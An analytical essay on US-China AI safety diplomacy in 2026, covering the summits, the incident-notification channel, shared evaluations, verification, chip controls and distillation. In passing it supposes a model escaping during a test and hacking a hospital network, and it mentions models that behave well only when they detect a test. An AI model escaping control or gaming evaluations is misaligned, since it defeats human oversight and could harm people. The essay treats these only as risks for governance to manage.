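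China's announcement did not confirm that aim or describe any agenda. Before the summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety, a phrase that could cover almost anything. On June 1 the *People's Daily* published a commentary that began by welcoming cooperation on AI. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) interprets the commentary as setting conditions for the talks.

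The next summit, in Washington from September 23 to 25, produced the first concrete arrangements. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

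The two official versions are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The Trump administration applies the term to AI in general, so its name for the dialogue isn't evidence that the two governments plan to discuss machines far beyond human ability.

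Bessent described the plans more fully on November 10. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

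The agreement Bessent described would extend the Lima agreement from nuclear weapons to warfare in general, if both governments confirm it. But Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention it, and Bessent described it both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". An autonomous drone that chose its own targets during a battle might violate the first version and comply with the second. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on guardrails, which is also missing from Xinhua's account. BigGo is a news aggregator, so its report is weaker evidence than Bessent's interview.

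Neither government appears to have published an account of the dialogue's November session. It may have taken place privately or as part of the summit. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Which agreements fit the Chinese texts?

An agreement is more likely to last if Chinese documents describe the same risk that American negotiators do, and support the same remedy and the proposed negotiating venue. Six possible agreements vary widely in how far they meet these conditions.

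| Possible agreement | Same risk? | Same remedy? | Same forum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors | Yes | Partly; China wants to keep releasing open-weight models | Probably, in the bilateral dialogue |
| CBRN safeguards | Mostly | Yes in guidance, but not in the main chatbot standard | Partly; China favors UN and treaty bodies |
| Incident notification | Yes, but with different ideas of an incident | Yes | Yes, the bilateral channel |
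| Shared evaluations | Yes | Yes for methods; no for rules set by one side | Yes for exchanges of methods |
| Verification | Partly | Little sign of support for foreign inspection | None agreed |
| Slowing development | Yes | No | None agreed |

**Non-state actors.** Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative already covered misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, so the two governments share this concern. Xiao Qian of CISS wrote during the week of the May summit that AI was giving such groups the ability to attack, especially in cybersecurity and biology.

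The most reliable way to keep a model from terrorists is not to publish its weights, but countries would find a general ban on publishing weights hard to agree on. It would hurt China more than the United States, because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading American companies mostly keep their models closed. Cai Cuihong, a deputy director at Fudan University's center on AI governance, warns that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange.

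A narrower agreement would cover only models that gave substantial help with tasks such as making a pathogen. This would fit the "tiered governance" that the Jamestown Foundation thinks China may adopt. The staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 suggests that Chinese companies can hold a model back when they see a reason to. But the two governments would need a common threshold, and therefore comparable tests.

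**CBRN safeguards.** All three editions of TC260's framework mention weapons of mass destruction. Concordia AI observes that the 2025 arms control white paper singled out chemicals. Biology has since received more attention. According to the title of a September 2026 Concordia AI brief, China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and risks from combining AI with biology.

An agreement on CBRN safeguards should be one of the easier ones to reach, even though China's main standard for chatbots doesn't test for them. Removing dangerous data from training and refusing dangerous requests would cost most companies little and give neither country an obvious advantage. Agreeing on a forum may be harder. According to Concordia AI, vice premier Ding Xuexiang praised the UN's record in nuclear and biological governance at Davos in 2025 and argued that the UN should play a central role in AI too. China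 has also worked on AI with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a treaty body with its own inspectors. Biological weapons have no comparable inspectors, and AI may add more to the danger from them than from chemical weapons.

**Incident notification** is the only one of the six that the two governments have formally agreed to. It addresses a danger Xiao raised in May, that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Suppose a Chinese model escaped during a test and broke into the computers of an American hospital network. A quick message from Beijing could stop American officials from retaliating against what looked like a state operation. It could also help them contain the model.

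The U.S.-China alert channel has no published definition of an incident. China's emergency guidelines for AI companies don't mention loss of control, so a Chinese official who relied on them might report a deepfake but have no category for a model that had escaped human control. Elias Mercer writes in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...* (EconoTimes, 2026) that public statements don't identify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

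The recipient might also distrust the message, because a government that had ordered the attack on the hospitals could send the same one and blame a runaway model. Technical evidence, such as records of what the model did, would make the message more convincing, but those records could expose a company's secrets.

The Chinese and American positions on shared evaluations are close. Bessent wants to exchange testing practices, and the July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan proposed shared testing platforms. Xiao recommends technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and Cai wants the countries to exchange methods for model evaluation and red teaming. However, Cai adds that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone.

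That condition allows an exchange of methods but probably not American tests of unreleased Chinese models. The best subject to start with may be models that behave well only when they notice a test. TC260 wrote about this problem in September 2026, developers in both countries face it, and a better way to detect it would have little military use. Tests of biological knowledge are riskier to share because the questions may reveal what an attacker needs to know. Developers could also train their models to pass any test they had seen, so the countries would have to keep some questions secret.

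It isn't clear which officials would do this work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security, industrial policy and diplomacy. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan says the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, could lead the Chinese delegation. Otherwise, he would expect the foreign ministry's arms control department to lead it. The industry ministry would be the better counterpart for discussions of industry standards. Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, reportedly helped arrange the dialogue with Bessent. A delegation led by economic or arms control officials would need technical advisers to avoid repeating the mismatch of 2024.

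**Verification.** Under an agreement to limit AI, each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. Chinese documents mostly discuss domestic checks. The testing system that Li Yangchun described for Framework 3.0 does not include foreign inspectors, and Cai's condition suggests that they would be unwelcome if the United States wrote the rules.

AI is also harder to inspect than weapons. A missile silo is visible from space, but a copy of a model fits on a few storage drives, and two data centers that look identical may be doing different work. Governments could more easily count large groups of advanced chips. But any Chinese record of where those chips are would also help the United States enforce its export controls, so China might refuse to provide one even if it wanted to verify a safety agreement.

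Framework 3.0 warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can control, which is the main reason scientists give for slowing AI development, but it also makes innovation the first priority. No Chinese leader has called for a pause. Ding came closest when he criticized "reckless competition", but he proposed rules under the UN rather than slower research.

China's foreign ministry and the Global Times both attacked Anthropic's September 2026 call for a slowdown, but the proposal also included chip restrictions, which gave them reason to reject it whatever they thought about slowing down.

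*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) quotes Trump as saying before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. He may have overstated China's agreement, but neither side agreed to slow AI development.

### UN bodies and the Shanghai organization

China prefers to set general AI rules at the UN. Xi's 2023 initiative supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. In late 2025 a World Internet Conference expert committee also proposed a UN-centered framework for frontier AI.

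Despite this preference, China has also worked in other forums. It signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit and agreed to a bilateral dialogue in 2026. Cai reconciles the two approaches by limiting bilateral talks to a small set of high-risk subjects and insisting that general governance include developing countries and not become a closed club. Sun's plan for nuclear weapons would similarly start with the two largest AI powers and later move to the UN.

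That route would probably work for incident notification, where two countries can start and others can join later. It would be harder to use for rules on open-weight models, because Chinese diplomats would have to defend in the UN a restriction that many poorer countries would see as a loss of access.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, gives China a forum of its own. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it aims to close the "intelligence gap" (智能鸿沟) between rich and developing countries. The organization could spread safety practices along with technology, for instance by teaching officials to test models. But countries that join for computing power and training have little reason to prioritize the risk of losing control of AI.

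### Chips, copied models and China's own controls

American chip controls have overshadowed AI talks since before the Geneva meeting. Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues report that China's main grievance is now export controls and restrictions on named companies rather than tariffs.

Around the May summit, the United States eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. The changes also cover data centers outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs will test the truce between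 the two countries.

Carnegie discusses a possible "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its controls in exchange for stronger Chinese safety commitments. The United States could not take back chips it had sold if China broke its promises, and without verification it might not know whether China had broken them. The offer may also be losing value to China. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. He was defending a "very firm line" on chip sales at the time, so he had reason to play down Chinese demand.

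American officials' own grievance is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

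The dispute affects safety talks because American companies that think Chinese rivals are copying their models will be reluctant to describe how they test and protect those models. Distillation can also pass on a model's abilities without all its safeguards, so both governments have a reason to discuss it as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

China's proposed export rules complicate its complaints about American ones. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that on October 16 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. It would exempt technology that developers have already made public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry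 said one aim was to prevent misuse.

In principle, China could use the licensing system to carry out its side of an agreement on dangerous models, because officials could block a particular export. It is uncertain whether they would use it that way. In July, when restrictions were still a rumor, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether the idea came from worries about AI's goals or from fear of losing Chinese know-how. The exemption for published technology suggests that misuse is not the main concern, since terrorists can download published models too.

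### American reluctance

The United States has been a difficult partner as well. The ChinaTalk speaker recalls that the Trump administration began by dismissing AI safety entirely. By May 2026, Bessent was promoting AI talks as a major achievement, but Trump still resists constraints. In September he called efforts to restrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, according to Lee. That month he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

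At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (Mercer, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026). His position rules out the general UN framework that China says it prefers, but leaves room for narrower agreements. The incident channel shows that his administration will accept a narrower agreement when it doesn't slow American companies.

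Bessent has tried to separate cooperation from competition. He argued in November that human involvement in military decisions had nothing to do with competition, while calling the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But the two can conflict. If AI gives faster armies an advantage, for example, each country will be tempted to reduce the human role to a quick approval, and neither will easily see whether the other has.

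### The optimists' case and the doubters' case

MIRI's memo on "promising signals", last updated on October 13, 2026, collects strong evidence for optimism. It includes Xi's warning about loss of control, the Lima agreement, Framework 3.0's passage on self-improvement, and Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 call for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". These come from different institutions over three years, so they are unlikely to reflect one official's passing interest.

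But the memo collects supportive statements and leaves out contrary ones. It omits the foreign ministry's rejection of a slowdown, which came a month before the memo's latest update. It also omits Xi's complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security, which he made in the same Shanghai speech that MIRI quotes. The quotations show that Chinese officials are willing to discuss AI risks. They are weaker evidence of support for an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, which is what MIRI most wants, because none of the quoted officials proposed one.

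Just before Trump arrived in May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. The essay argued that only China and the United States could lead other countries toward effective governance. It supports optimists about coordination better than another speech would, because the institute is close to China's security authorities, who have little professional reason to welcome cooperation with Washington.

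Xiao Qian's optimism is more limited. She calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow subjects where the countries' interests clearly overlap, such as joint exercises and shared definitions of risk. The results of 2026 fit her advice fairly well.

Skeptics can point out that the agreements require little. A few days before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, told readers to "expect little agreement". The leaders then produced a dialogue and a channel for incidents, but neither obliges a company to test, delay or change a model. Carnegie regards skepticism about the talks as appropriate after Geneva, but still considers the danger shared, because a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere.

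If Chinese officials entered the talks because they saw little downside, as the speaker in ChinaTalk believes, they may leave when they see a larger one. An American president who wants AI left as it is may do the same. An incident channel could still survive, since each government would want to be warned if the other lost control of a model. It would be tested when, during a dispute over chips, one government had to report a failure by its own leading company to the rival most likely to take advantage of it.
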